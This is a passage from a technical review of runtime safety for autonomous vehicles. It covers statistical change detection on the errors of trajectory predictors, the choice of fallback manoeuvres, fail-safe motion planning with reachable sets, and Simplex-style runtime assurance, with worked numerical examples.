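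*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes a system that estimates how safe an action is, compares each estimate with a revised one at the next step, and raises the threshold for trusting the normal controller if the earlier estimates were too optimistic. In one test, a simulated car had to reach goals while avoiding obstacles, and each version was run 25 times for 1,000 steps.

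| Gate | Unsafe steps per run | Steps in fallback | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 287.2 | – | 5.92 |
| Fixed threshold | 140.1 | 435.0 | 1.16 |
| Adaptive, 20% target | 36.0 | 424.4 | 1.20 |
| Adaptive, 10% target | 19.9 | 463.4 | 0.80 |

At the 20% target, the adaptive gate had about a quarter as many unsafe steps as the fixed one and used the fallback slightly less, so the improvement came from switching at better moments. But both gates reduced the number of goals the car reached by about four-fifths. The count of unsafe steps is also based on the system's learned estimate of safety, not on actual collisions. Huriot and colleagues call their guarantee "soft" and state that it doesn't certify the fallback as safe.

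Correcting a learned estimate with another estimate from the same model can fail if the model is wrong about the world. Cao and Bansal (2026) showed this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that drove onto a slippery patch, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in its training data. Ensemble disagreement stayed low and the gate by Huriot and colleagues reacted too weakly, so the car hit an obstacle with either method. Cao and Bansal instead measured the error between the model's predictions and what the car then observed. This error rose as soon as the car reached the patch, and the fallback steered it clear in time.

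The method limits how cautious the car can become, using a maximum set from earlier runs. Without this limit, the system would start considering physically impossible situations. But with the limit, the formal guarantee holds only if the new run is comparable to the earlier ones, which is the assumption that adaptive methods were meant to remove.

Other methods combine the two approaches. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses thresholds from stored examples until a statistical test shows that they no longer fit, then switches to adaptive ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) measures something that affects how people move, such as traffic density, and recalibrates on artificial examples generated for its current value. This can prepare a vehicle for a crowded street before it makes its first bad forecast there, but not for a change that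 its developers didn't think to measure, such as a tractor with a long trailer in otherwise normal traffic.

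## Detecting a failing predictor over time

A gate that compares each score with a fixed or adaptive threshold evaluates every forecast separately. But the predictor replaces its forecast several times a second, and a good forecast often follows a bad one. *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) compared a predictor's first forecast in each scene with the one it made two seconds later. The forecast went from far off to very accurate in some scenes and from accurate to poor in others, for example because a driver did something unexpected.

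One uncertain frame (the data from a single cycle) is weak evidence that the predictor is failing. The predictor can also be failing without any single error standing out, for example if every error in an unfamiliar district is a little larger than usual.

A monitor can deal with both problems by tracking the errors of past forecasts. Once the other road users have moved, it compares their positions with the forecasts and looks for a lasting rise in the error. Because it measures the error directly, it doesn't depend on the predictor's own confidence. The five models that all wrongly predicted that the oncoming car would brake had a low uncertainty score, but their errors would still have been large.

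### Detection delay and mean time to false alarm

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The predictor's errors follow one distribution until some unknown time and a different one afterwards, and the monitor must detect the change. *Detection delay* is the time from the change to the alarm. *Mean time to false alarm* is the average time until the monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined when the time of the change is unknown and has no assumed distribution, which is why engineers use the mean time to false alarm instead.

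Detecting a change sooner usually means more false alarms. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, give an example with noisy readings, with a standard deviation of 1, that average 0 until step 500 and 0.1 afterwards. The change is too small to see by eye. With an alarm limit of 2, the monitor detected it after 60 steps. A limit of 1 would have detected it much sooner but would have raised a false alarm at step 112.

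### The cumulative-sum rule

That monitor used the cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let $x_t$ be the latest deviation, meaning how far the forecast error is above its normal average. The monitor adds each deviation to a running sum, subtracts a fixed allowance $k$, and never lets the sum fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + x_t - k), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

It raises an alarm when $W_t$ goes above a limit $h$. The table shows two cases with an allowance of 0.2 and a limit of 1.0.

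| Step | Lasting rise: deviation | Sum | Single large error: deviation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 1.4 (alarm) | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A rule that raised an alarm for any single deviation above 0.8 would instead react to the lone 0.9 and miss the lasting rise. Without the floor at zero, a long run of good forecasts would push the sum far below zero, and it would have to climb all the way back before a later failure could trigger an alarm.

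Engineers usually set the allowance to half the rise they want to detect quickly. *Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from a quality control textbook, compares the cumulative sum with a chart that tests each reading separately. When the average rose by one standard deviation, the cumulative sum detected it after about 10 readings and the single-reading chart after 44. When it rose by three standard deviations, the single-reading chart was slightly faster, taking 2.0 readings instead of 2.6. Engineers therefore often run both, and a vehicle could too.

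With the textbook's settings, the cumulative sum raises a false alarm every 465 readings on average. That may be fine in a factory that takes a reading every hour, but at ten readings a second it means a false alarm every 47 seconds.

A higher limit makes false alarms much rarer at a fairly modest cost in delay. If $M$ is the mean time to false alarm in steps, Xie and colleagues give the approximate delay of a well-designed cumulative sum, for large $M$, as

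$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln M}{D}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the distribution after the change differs from the one before. If both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation and their means differ by $\delta$ standard deviations, $D = \delta^2/2$. For a rise of one standard deviation at ten readings a second, allowing one false alarm an hour gives a detection delay of about 2.1 seconds, and allowing one every 100 hours gives about 3.0 seconds.

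These figures assume that readings are independent, but forecast errors are not. If a three-second forecast is made every tenth of a second, consecutive forecasts overlap by 2.9 seconds, so one surprising manoeuvre can enter the sum about 30 times. A limit chosen from the formula would then cause more false alarms than intended.

### From factories to forecasts

*Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2024) applies the rule to the errors of trajectory predictors. The researchers created unfamiliar scenes by slightly altering a vehicle's recorded history, which more than doubled the ADE on average. In one example, the change came at step 490 and the alarm at step 504.

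The version of the rule tested adds the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the latest error after a failure divided by its probability in normal operation. When the monitor was given both distributions, the worst-case average delay was 3 steps. Two standard statistical tests took 15 and 50 steps at the same mean time to false alarm.

A real monitor wouldn't know what errors to expect after a failure, so Guo and colleagues also tried assuming only a minimum rise. It is safer to assume too small a rise than too large. When the true rise was 2.5, a monitor designed for a rise of 1 detected it, but monitors designed for 5 and 10 failed. The bell-curve case shows why, since a monitor designed for a rise of 5 has an allowance of 2.5, and a true rise of 2.5 therefore adds nothing to the sum on average.

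### Why normal errors rise and fall

Forecast errors also change when nothing is wrong with the predictor. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) found that errors fall into a low mode and a high mode. The paper tested two predictors, GRIP++ and FQA, on NGSIM (American motorways), nuScenes and ApolloScape (dense traffic in Beijing). The high mode contained 5.9% of GRIP++'s errors on NGSIM and 42.3% of FQA's errors on ApolloScape.

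Forecasting is easy while everyone carries on as before and harder when drivers react to one another, brake suddenly or emerge from behind something. These moments can come without any visible change in conditions. In an example from the paper, the errors switched modes while the number of road users, their speeds and how the map looked stayed almost the same. One plausible explanation is that the errors depend on what a single driver is about to do, which none of those measurements capture.

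An ordinary cumulative sum can raise a false alarm during a spell in the high-error mode. If engineers raise the limit to prevent this, the monitor detects failures more slowly on quiet roads. Guo and Su instead estimate the mode from each new error and keep a separate sum and limit for each mode. In simulated sequences where the next mode depended on the present one, this cut the detection delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. When the mode never changed, the delay fell only from 12.3 steps to 11.8.

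The drawback is that the monitor uses the error itself to decide which errors are normal. A failing predictor produces large errors, so the monitor at first assigns them to the high mode and compares them with errors from busy traffic. It may then miss a failure on a quiet road if the errors would be normal at a crowded junction. The monitor also detects only changes from the predictor's usual performance, which may already include dangerous errors in the high mode.

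### Comparing blocks of paired errors

A later paper, *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026), also considers the order of the errors. It describes normal errors with a hidden Markov model, in which an unobserved mode switches with fixed probabilities and each mode has its own error distribution. The estimated chance of switching at each step ranged from 0.15 for cars following one another on a motorway to 0.91 in areas full of pedestrians.

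The order of the errors can show a change that their sizes alone do not. For example, the sequences 1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3 and 1, 3, 1, 3, 1, 3 contain the same errors, but neighbouring pairs in the first are mostly (1, 1) and (3, 3), while those in the second are all (1, 3) or (3, 1).

The detector works as follows:

1. It collects a block of 50 errors and pairs each error with the one before it.
2. It measures the distance $D_{\text{block}}$ between the pairs in this block and pairs from familiar driving.
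3. It adds $D_{\text{block}} - 0.05$ to a running sum, with a floor at zero, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit.

The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the two sets through a similarity function $s$. This function is 1 for identical pairs and approaches 0 for very different ones:

$$D_{\text{block}}^2 = \text{avg}\, s(X,X') + \text{avg}\, s(Y,Y') - 2\,\text{avg}\, s(X,Y)$$

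$X$ and $X'$ are pairs from the new block, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are pairs from familiar driving. If the two sets have the same distribution, pairs from different sets are as similar as pairs from the same set, and the distance is zero apart from sampling noise. The method needs no assumption about what errors will look like after a failure.

The offset of 0.05 is the average distance for familiar blocks. If the two are exactly equal, familiar blocks leave the sum unchanged on average, when they should lower it. The sum could then drift up to the limit by chance, so a monitor in a real vehicle would need a slightly larger offset.

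The paper proves that the mean time to false alarm grows exponentially with the limit, while the bound on the delay grows only linearly. The ordinary cumulative sum has the same favourable trade-off.

### What the test results mean for driving

The table compares the new detector with the 2025 one and with a likelihood-based score computed from each frame's error separately. The percentages are false-alarm rates at the threshold that detects 95% of unfamiliar cases.

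| Method | NGSIM | nuScenes | ApolloScape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-frame score: AUROC | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| 2025 detector: AUROC | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 2026 detector: AUROC | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Single-frame score: false alarms | 62% | 71% | 78% |
| 2025 detector: false alarms | 36% | 43% | 51% |
| 2026 detector: false alarms | 24% | 31% | 39% |

All the methods used the same sequence of errors, so the results are good evidence that combining errors over time works better than judging each one alone. They don't show that tracking errors works better than using an uncertainty score, because the accuracy tests did not include an ensemble or any other score available before the error is known.

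Even the best false-alarm rate is far too high for a gate that stops the car. In the earlier example of 100 harmful cases in a million decisions, a 24% false-alarm rate would produce about 2,500 false alarms for every correct one. There would be fewer separate interruptions, because a running sum that has passed its limit tends to stay above it for a while. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but increase the delay, which neither measure in the table includes.

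The paper reports that the new detector's delay was 15% to 35% shorter than those of earlier methods at a comparable mean time to false alarm. In one comparison, its delay was 17.5 steps, against 26.9 for the 2025 detector. But a detector that decides only at the end of each 50-step block could not have a worst-case delay as short as 17.5 steps. The tests may have used overlapping blocks, since the paper mentions a sliding window when it discusses computing requirements. It gives the mean time to false alarm in this comparison as about 2, without a unit. If this is a logarithm, as in the 2025 paper, the mean time is about 100 steps, or only about ten seconds at ten forecasts a second.

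The unfamiliar cases were also artificial. Guo and Su moved recorded positions by about half a metre on average, and never more than a metre, in ways that raised the forecasts' average ADE from 1.17 to 2.89 metres. This imitates a tracking fault reasonably well, but it doesn't show how the detector would handle the tractor with a long trailer. The tests also didn't distinguish harmful mispredictions from harmless ones or connect the alarm to a fallback.

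### When the error becomes known too late

The main objection to monitoring past errors is delay, which also limits adaptive thresholds. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 45 metres before the full error of a three-second forecast is known.

Published detection delays can leave out the wait for the true positions needed to calculate each error. In Guo and colleagues' example, each error belongs to the step at which the predictor made the forecast, but calculating it requires the vehicle's true positions over the next six steps. The alarm reported at step 504 could not have sounded before step 510, so the real delay is 20 steps instead of 14. On NGSIM, where the forecasts covered 25 steps, the wait would add 25 steps. The 2025 paper by Guo and Su gives the extra delay as one time step, which would be right only for forecasts one step ahead.

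One way to detect failure sooner is to use errors over shorter horizons. Dixit and colleagues keep a separate record of errors for each horizon. At every step, their system compares the present position with the forecasts made one step ago, two steps ago, and so on. The one-step error is available almost immediately.

Suppose the predictor in the left-turn example makes a forecast every tenth of a second, and each forecast has the oncoming car braking immediately at 3 metres per second squared. The car keeps its speed, so each forecast is wrong by 0.375 metres after half a second. With an allowance of 0.2 metres and a limit of 1.0, each error adds 0.175 to the sum, and the sixth error triggers the alarm. This happens one second after the first forecast, when the car has travelled 15 metres.

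If the self-driving car was still waiting during that second, the alarm comes before it begins to turn. If it started to turn at once, it is a third of the way through the turn when the alarm comes, and whether the fallback can still work depends on the car's position and speed.

Short-horizon errors are small, so noise in the measured positions can hide them, and an allowance large enough to cover the noise might also cover the 0.375-metre error. They also can't reveal that a forecast which is accurate at first will be wrong later. If the predictor expects the oncoming driver to brake in two seconds, the short-horizon error stays at zero until then. The problem is worse for the crossing ship, which may behave exactly as predicted for ten minutes before its forecast turn towards the harbour is due.

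Tracking prediction errors is suited to lasting problems, such as snow, a faulty sensor or a district where people drive differently, because errors on earlier vehicles can warn the planner before an error matters. It can't give much warning when a single driver does something surprising after a series of good forecasts. To handle that, the planner needs forecasts that include the alternative, or a margin that allows for it. At sea there may be too few errors to track, since a block of 50 takes 100 minutes when positions arrive every two minutes.

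### Returning control to the learned system

After an alarm, the gate also needs a rule for when the planner can rely on the forecast again. With a single threshold for both directions, small fluctuations in the score can cause repeated switching. If the threshold were 1.0, scores of 0.95, 1.05, 0.97 and 1.03 would start the fallback, end it and start it again. Separate thresholds prevent this. For example, the gate could switch to the fallback above 1.0 and return control to the planner only below 0.3, so the same scores would cause only one switch. Jäger and colleagues' dwell time also limits switching, but the forecasts may not have improved by the time it ends.

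A cumulative sum needs two changes before it can serve as the exit score. Guo and Su reset their sums to zero after an alarm so that monitoring can start afresh. If the gate treated that zero as a low score, it would return control immediately. The sum should therefore keep running while the predictor makes forecasts in the background. With an allowance of 0.2 and deviations back at 0.1, a sum of 1.4 takes 11 steps to fall to 0.3. The sum also needs an upper limit, because 100 deviations of 0.6 would otherwise raise it by 40, which would take 400 steps to reverse at the same rate.

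The monitor could be more sensitive just after control returns. The quality-control textbook describes giving the sum a head start when a machine restarts after a repair, so that it begins at half the alarm limit instead of zero. For a rise of one standard deviation, this shortened the average detection delay from 10.4 readings to 6.4, while the mean time to a false alarm fell only from 465 readings to 430.

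In the original Simplex architecture, a controller that proposed an unsafe action stayed off until someone re-enabled it by hand. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added two alternative rules for returning control automatically. The first simulates the neural controller for a number of steps from the current state and returns control only if the simulation does not trigger the fallback. The second returns control only when the system is a set distance from the boundary at which the fallback takes over.

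A simulated rover used the distance rule while trying to reach a target among fixed obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 metres per second, the rover needs 0.2 metres to stop. The fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 metres of an obstacle, which is the stopping distance plus a safety distance and a small allowance for the sensors. Control returns only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The extra 0.4 metres is the distance the rover can cover in five time steps.

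A predictor that has just failed is likely to fail again unless it is retrained or its surroundings change. Phan and colleagues also retrained the neural controller while the fallback was in charge, to make it less likely to repeat its mistake. The original controller, running alone, proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of 1,000 test runs. After about 71,000 updates, that number fell to 8, and the number of runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

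In the rover system, the choice of return rule doesn't affect safety, because the module that starts the fallback checks every action and can always step in again in time. But an uncertainty gate can miss the next failure, so returning control too early is risky. The simulation rule is also harder to use in traffic. The rover's obstacles stood still, but a car would have to simulate how other drivers will move, and the obvious way to do that is with the predictor whose uncertainty triggered the fallback. Waiting for the situation to end avoids the need for this simulation. In the left turn, the car can stay behind the line until the oncoming car has passed, and after that the uncertain forecast no longer matters.

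## When a fallback is safe to use

Waiting behind the line is about as safe as a fallback can be, because the car is already stopped where other drivers expect it to be. Most fallbacks are riskier because the car is moving, somebody may be close behind, and the fault that caused the alarm may also affect the fallback.

### Types of fallback

| Fallback | What the vehicle does | What it depends on |
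|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | Reduces speed but continues along its route | Enough time for the lower speed to help |
| Planning for worst-case motion | Keeps out of every place the others could reach | Correct limits on how others can move |
| Following a stored safe path | Brakes or swerves along a path it checked earlier | A check that still applies |
| Stopping | Comes to a standstill | A safe place to stand |
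| Handing over to a person | Asks a driver or remote operator to take control | An attentive person and enough time |

Slowing down mainly gains time. A car braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 18.75 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, but only 8.3 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. The car still needs a way to avoid a collision if the danger turns out to be real.

Handing control to a person involves a similar delay. If the person takes four seconds to understand the situation and take control, a car at 15 metres per second travels 60 metres in that time, so it needs another fallback until then. A remote operator may also be busy with other vehicles. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, criticise earlier systems for assuming that handover is always safe.

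### Stopping in the wrong place

A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a constant rate $a$ stops after $v/a$ seconds and $v^2/(2a)$ metres. At 15 metres per second and 6 metres per second squared, that is 2.5 seconds and 18.75 metres, not counting any reaction delay. Whether stopping is safe depends on where the car ends up and who is behind it.

Traffic approaching from behind on a motorway might be travelling at 36 metres per second (130 km/h). At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at the same rate needs 162 metres to stop for a car standing in the lane. *Automated vehicles* (2026) considers the hard shoulder the least risky place to stop in most cases, and argues that a car that has had to stop in a motorway lane should have a strong incentive to rejoin the traffic or reach the shoulder. In towns, the speed difference is smaller and drivers are more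 used to stationary cars.

A motorway fallback can end with the car still moving. *SanDRA* (2025), which checks driving decisions made by a language model, gives the example of a fallback that ends by switching to a cruise controller that provably keeps a safe distance from the car ahead.

At a railway crossing, stopping can be the worst choice. Suppose the danger zone around the tracks is 10 metres long, and the front of a 5-metre car travelling at 15 metres per second is 15 metres from the zone when an alarm sounds. Full braking would leave the front of the car 3.75 metres inside the zone, while continuing at the same speed would get the whole car across in two seconds. The car must therefore check that there is room on the far side while it can still stop before the zone.

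A car that is being followed closely can sometimes avoid being hit from behind by braking more gently. In the earlier example, a driver 15 metres behind hit the self-driving car when both braked equally hard. If that driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared and the self-driving car at only 4, they stop about 2 metres apart. But the self-driving car then needs 28 metres to stop instead of 19, and it may not have that much room ahead.

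A stop that avoids a collision can still cause other problems. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analyses public records of driverless cars whose stops blocked traffic, got in the way of emergency crews or made access difficult for passengers and pedestrians.

Steering may be a better fallback when there is free space beside the car. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat, 2026) reports that evasive steering avoided 81% of collisions in tests and reduced the average remaining impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. But the car depends on its sensors to detect whether the space is free.

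Engineers can state in advance the conditions under which each response is safe. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) works out when a car turning across the path of an oncoming car can safely brake as hard as possible. The paper suggests building a catalogue of responses, each with its own condition, so that the car can choose one whose condition holds.

### Fallbacks that use the same faulty sensor

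A fallback may fail for the same reason as the system it replaces. If low sun blinds the camera, the forecast becomes unreliable, and it also becomes risky to swerve into a lane that the camera shows as empty. A second planner adds little protection if it uses the same incorrect camera data as the first.

A fallback that works without perception has its own risks. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2017) examined a vehicle that follows another one slowly along the hard shoulder. Its fallback, Safe Halt, uses no perception of the surroundings. The paper did not count unexpected hard braking as a hazard, because the vehicle moves so slowly. But if Safe Halt failed to stop the vehicle, the vehicle could drift into the path of lorries in the next lane or hit a broken-down car on the shoulder.

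A *minimal risk manoeuvre* is one intended to bring a vehicle to a low-risk state. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a manoeuvre carried out without analysing the surroundings shouldn't be called one. The possibility that it ends safely isn't enough, since any manoeuvre might end safely.

One solution is to check the fallback while the sensors that detect obstacles still work, and to choose one that the vehicle can carry out without them. For example, a car whose camera fails can brake to a stop using only its speed and steering sensors, provided it had already confirmed 30 clear metres ahead.

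### Why worst-case planners freeze

A planner that prepares for the worst case doesn't need an accurate forecast. It computes a *reachable set*, which contains every position another road user could reach within given limits, and keeps out of it. But these sets grow quickly.

Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared. After one second, it could be anywhere within a 5-metre stretch of road. The stretch grows to 20 metres after two seconds and 45 metres after three, not counting the car's own length or any change of lane. In dense traffic, these stretches soon cover the whole road, so the planner rejects every path and the vehicle *freezes*, braking or standing still when a human driver would carry on.

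Assuming that other drivers obey traffic rules shrinks the set of positions their cars could reach. Suppose a left turn takes three seconds and an oncoming car is travelling at 15 metres per second. If that car might accelerate at 5 metres per second squared, it has to be more than 67.5 metres away when the turn begins. If the planner assumes that the driver won't exceed 15 metres per second, the car only has to be more than 45 metres away. This assumption permits many more turns, but it doesn't cover drivers who speed up to beat the turning car.

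Definitions of the worst case can therefore differ greatly between worst-case methods. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) tested a Simplex system on one-tenth-scale racing cars. The system computes in detail where its own car could go, but assumes that opponents keep their speed and direction for a short time. A sudden swerve by an opponent would violate that assumption.

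A planner can also freeze because it checks too much of its plan at once. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second, 20 metres behind another, might plan to hold its speed for five seconds and cover 75 metres. The car ahead could brake and stop within 19 metres, so the whole plan is unsafe in the worst case. The following car can still safely drive on for another fifth of a second if it can brake in time afterwards. The planner only needs to check that short piece of the plan and the fallback that would follow it.

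### Keeping a checked fallback available

This idea leads to a guarantee that doesn't depend on spotting bad forecasts. The vehicle carries out a new plan only if a checked fallback is still available from where the plan leads. Otherwise it carries out the last fallback it checked. Magdici and Althoff, in *Fail-Safe Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, used an early version that always kept an emergency stop in reserve. Pek and Althoff (2021), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, developed it into a safety layer that works with any planner, including a neural network. In each planning cycle:

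1. The main planner proposes a path based on the most likely motion of the other road users.
2. The safety layer computes everywhere the others could legally go.
3. It looks for a fallback that branches off the proposed path, avoids all those places and ends in a state that stays safe.
4. If it finds one, the car follows the proposed path as far as the branching point and stores the new fallback.
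5. If not, the car keeps to the path and fallback it stored in the previous cycle.

The proof shows by induction that the car always has a safe path. At the start, the car is standing still in a safe place, and its fallback is to stay there. Now suppose that in some cycle it has a checked path ending in a fallback. If the next check succeeds, the car has a new safe path. If the check fails, the old path is still safe, because the earlier check covered everything the other road users were allowed to do until the end of the fallback. Either way, the car has a safe path in the next cycle, where the same argument applies.

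The end of the fallback matters because a path can be free of collisions for five seconds and leave the car about to crash in the sixth. Pek and Althoff therefore require it to end in an *invariably safe* state, one from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. Standing still in a suitable place qualifies. So does driving behind another car at a distance of at least

$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2a} - \frac{v_b^2}{2a_b} + v\,\delta$$

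Here $v$ and $a$ are the self-driving car's speed and braking rate, $v_b$ and $a_b$ are those of the car ahead, and $\delta$ is the reaction time. The formula applies when the car ahead can brake at least as hard as the self-driving car. If both cars travel at 15 metres per second and brake equally hard, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds requires a gap of 4.5 metres.

The guarantee's three main assumptions are that other road users obey the traffic rules built into the prediction, that the car detects them as soon as they come into view, and that drivers behind keep their distance. Because of the last assumption, the safety layer ignores following vehicles in the car's own lane, so the fallback can still lead to a rear-end crash. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (2020) likewise assumes that other vehicles won't hit whatever is directly in front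 of them.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), by Pek, Althoff and two colleagues, calls this goal *legal safety*. It means the car never causes an accident as long as other road users obey the rules. Someone who breaks the rules can still cause one, and Pek and Althoff note that the system could then show who was at fault.

### The latest moment to switch

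The same check also tells the car how long it can wait. Pek and Althoff define the *time-to-react* as the last moment on the proposed path at which a safe way out is guaranteed to exist. With $x(t)$ for the car's state at time $t$ and $\mathcal S(t)$ for the set of invariably safe states,

$$t_{\text{TTR}} = \sup\{\,t : x(t) \in \mathcal S(t)\,\}$$

where $\sup$ stands for the latest such time. Suppose a car at 15 metres per second has a stationary obstacle 45 metres ahead and can only brake, at 6 metres per second squared. The braking itself takes 18.75 metres, which leaves 26.25 metres, or 1.75 seconds of driving. Any delay between the decision and the braking comes out of that time.

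| Delay before braking | Total distance to stop | Latest decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.75 m | 1.75 s from now |
| 0.3 s | 23.25 m | 1.45 s from now |
| 1.0 s | 33.75 m | 0.75 s from now |

A car can start its fallback later if it swerves instead of braking. Pek and Althoff's experiments limit braking to 4 metres per second squared and sideways acceleration to 8, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. At 15 metres per second, a car within those limits needs 32.6 metres to stop but 18.5 metres to move over by one lane. If the next lane is free, it can start to swerve almost a second after it would have had to start braking. A ship takes far longer to stop or turn, so it must start its fallback much earlier.

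In the left turn, the deadline comes just before the car enters the oncoming lane, because until then it can stop in a safe place. After that, its only reasonable fallback is to finish the turn, so before entering it has to check that it can finish even if the oncoming driver keeps going straight. With the oncoming car 45 metres away, the two cars would reach the crossing point at nearly the same time, so the check fails and the turning car waits, even if all five models in the ensemble predict with high confidence that the other driver will brake.

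### Tests in a real car

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one set, they replaced the normal planner with one that chose speeds at random, wove from side to side and ignored obstacles. The safety layer stopped the car in front of a foam dummy vehicle. In another test, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked hard, and the car swerved onto the shoulder. In a third, the car swerved into the next lane to avoid a foam pedestrian. The car stayed safe in all 127 experiments, and in these three examples each check by the safety layer took between 13 and 26 milliseconds.

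They also tested how often the layer would interfere with ordinary driving. A person drove a 17-kilometre route near Munich four times in afternoon traffic, and the team later ran the recorded drives through the software. In the drive with the most interventions, the layer would have switched to a fallback in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.6%.

After inspecting all 101 interventions, the team judged 47 to be justified. In 26 of these the human driver was too close to the car ahead, and in 3 a pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road. In the other 18, the car's information about its surroundings was too uncertain to rule out a collision, which is a good reason for caution but doesn't mean there was danger. Of the 54 unjustified interventions, 33 happened because the software lacked rules on right of way, so it predicted that oncoming cars would turn in front of the car. The rest came from errors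 in the optimisation software and from a vehicle leaving the mapped area.

The longest unjustified intervention lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. That is mild compared with an unnecessary emergency stop, but drivers behind might still notice it. The recorded drives are also a fairly easy test, because the car had right of way on most of the route. They don't show how long the car would wait to turn left across busy traffic.

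The guarantee also depends on the values engineers assume. The driving experiments assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres per second. A running child is faster, so the reachable set would be too small to include every position the child could reach.

### Black-Box Simplex

The original Simplex architecture needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe beforehand, which is difficult for complicated systems. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement by checking each backup plan as it is produced, so neither the main controller nor the backup has to be reliable.

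At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds a sequence of commands meant to bring the system to safety. A decision module simulates the whole sequence. If the system stays safe throughout and would remain safe if the last command repeated forever, the module stores the sequence and carries out its first command. If not, or if the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the sequence it stored earlier. The proof of safety uses the same induction as before.

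Mehmood and colleagues point out that safety alone is trivial to achieve, because a decision module that rejected every new sequence would also be safe. They therefore also prove a *transparency* theorem. Under this theorem, the main controller keeps full control if all its commands leave a safe way out, if the backup controller always finds one when it exists, and if the decision module always recognises it.

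In one simulation, 12 robots had to cross a circle to the opposite side. The module rejected the proposed sequence ten times, but all the robots arrived and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the required 1.7. In another, F-16 aircraft flew towards the centre of a circle, with collision-avoidance neural networks as the backup controller. When the networks were used alone with three aircraft, two passed within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept all three at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but the minimum separation was 5,342 feet with the networks alone and 1,600 feet with Black-Box Simplex, which therefore made much smaller detours.

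These results rely on an accurate model of how everything moves. They also come from settings where one system controlled all the robots or aircraft, so none had intentions of its own. On the road, the decision module would need reachable sets for the other drivers, which would bring back the freezing problem.

A stored path also helps when software runs late. *Safety-oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (Emam and Gerdts, 2025) describes a separate backup process that supplies a path to a stop whenever the main planner misses its deadline. The method assumes that the planner receives the correct position and speed of every obstacle, so the backup doesn't protect against faulty perception.

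### Preparing for a perception failure

Sinha and colleagues designed a planner that relies on a neural network's estimate of the vehicle's position while the error stays within a set limit. A monitor checks for signs that the error has exceeded that limit. The fallback uses only the sensors that still work, and it has to bring the vehicle into a *recovery set*, a group of states in which the vehicle can remain safe without the network.

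The planner is a robust version of MPC that allows for every disturbance and estimation error within set limits. At each step, it computes a normal plan and a fallback plan that begin with the same action, so the vehicle can take that action without giving up the fallback. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the vehicle follows the fallback plan from the previous step.

A test with a simulated drone shows why a planner should prepare its fallback in advance. The drone had to fly across a road, and its fallback was to land. When its vision failed, a planner that had not prepared a fallback landed it on the road. The planner by Sinha and colleagues slowed the drone down and kept it close enough to land on the near side until it had found a way to reach the far side. The test used a perfect failure monitor, so the result demonstrates only the planning, not the detection of failures.

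The team tested the monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing down a runway. The network had learned from 40,000 images taken on clear mornings, but the aircraft also met rain, snow and darkness. Its fallback was to brake to a stop, which it could do using only its speed sensor. The team used conformal prediction to limit the monitor's chance of missing a perception fault, calibrating it on 100 runs and testing it on 900 more.

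With a limit of 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Monitors with limits as low as 5% rarely stopped an aircraft whose vision was working within its error limit. In over 80% of the cases where the fallback started, the aircraft would have failed without it. The other stops were unnecessary.

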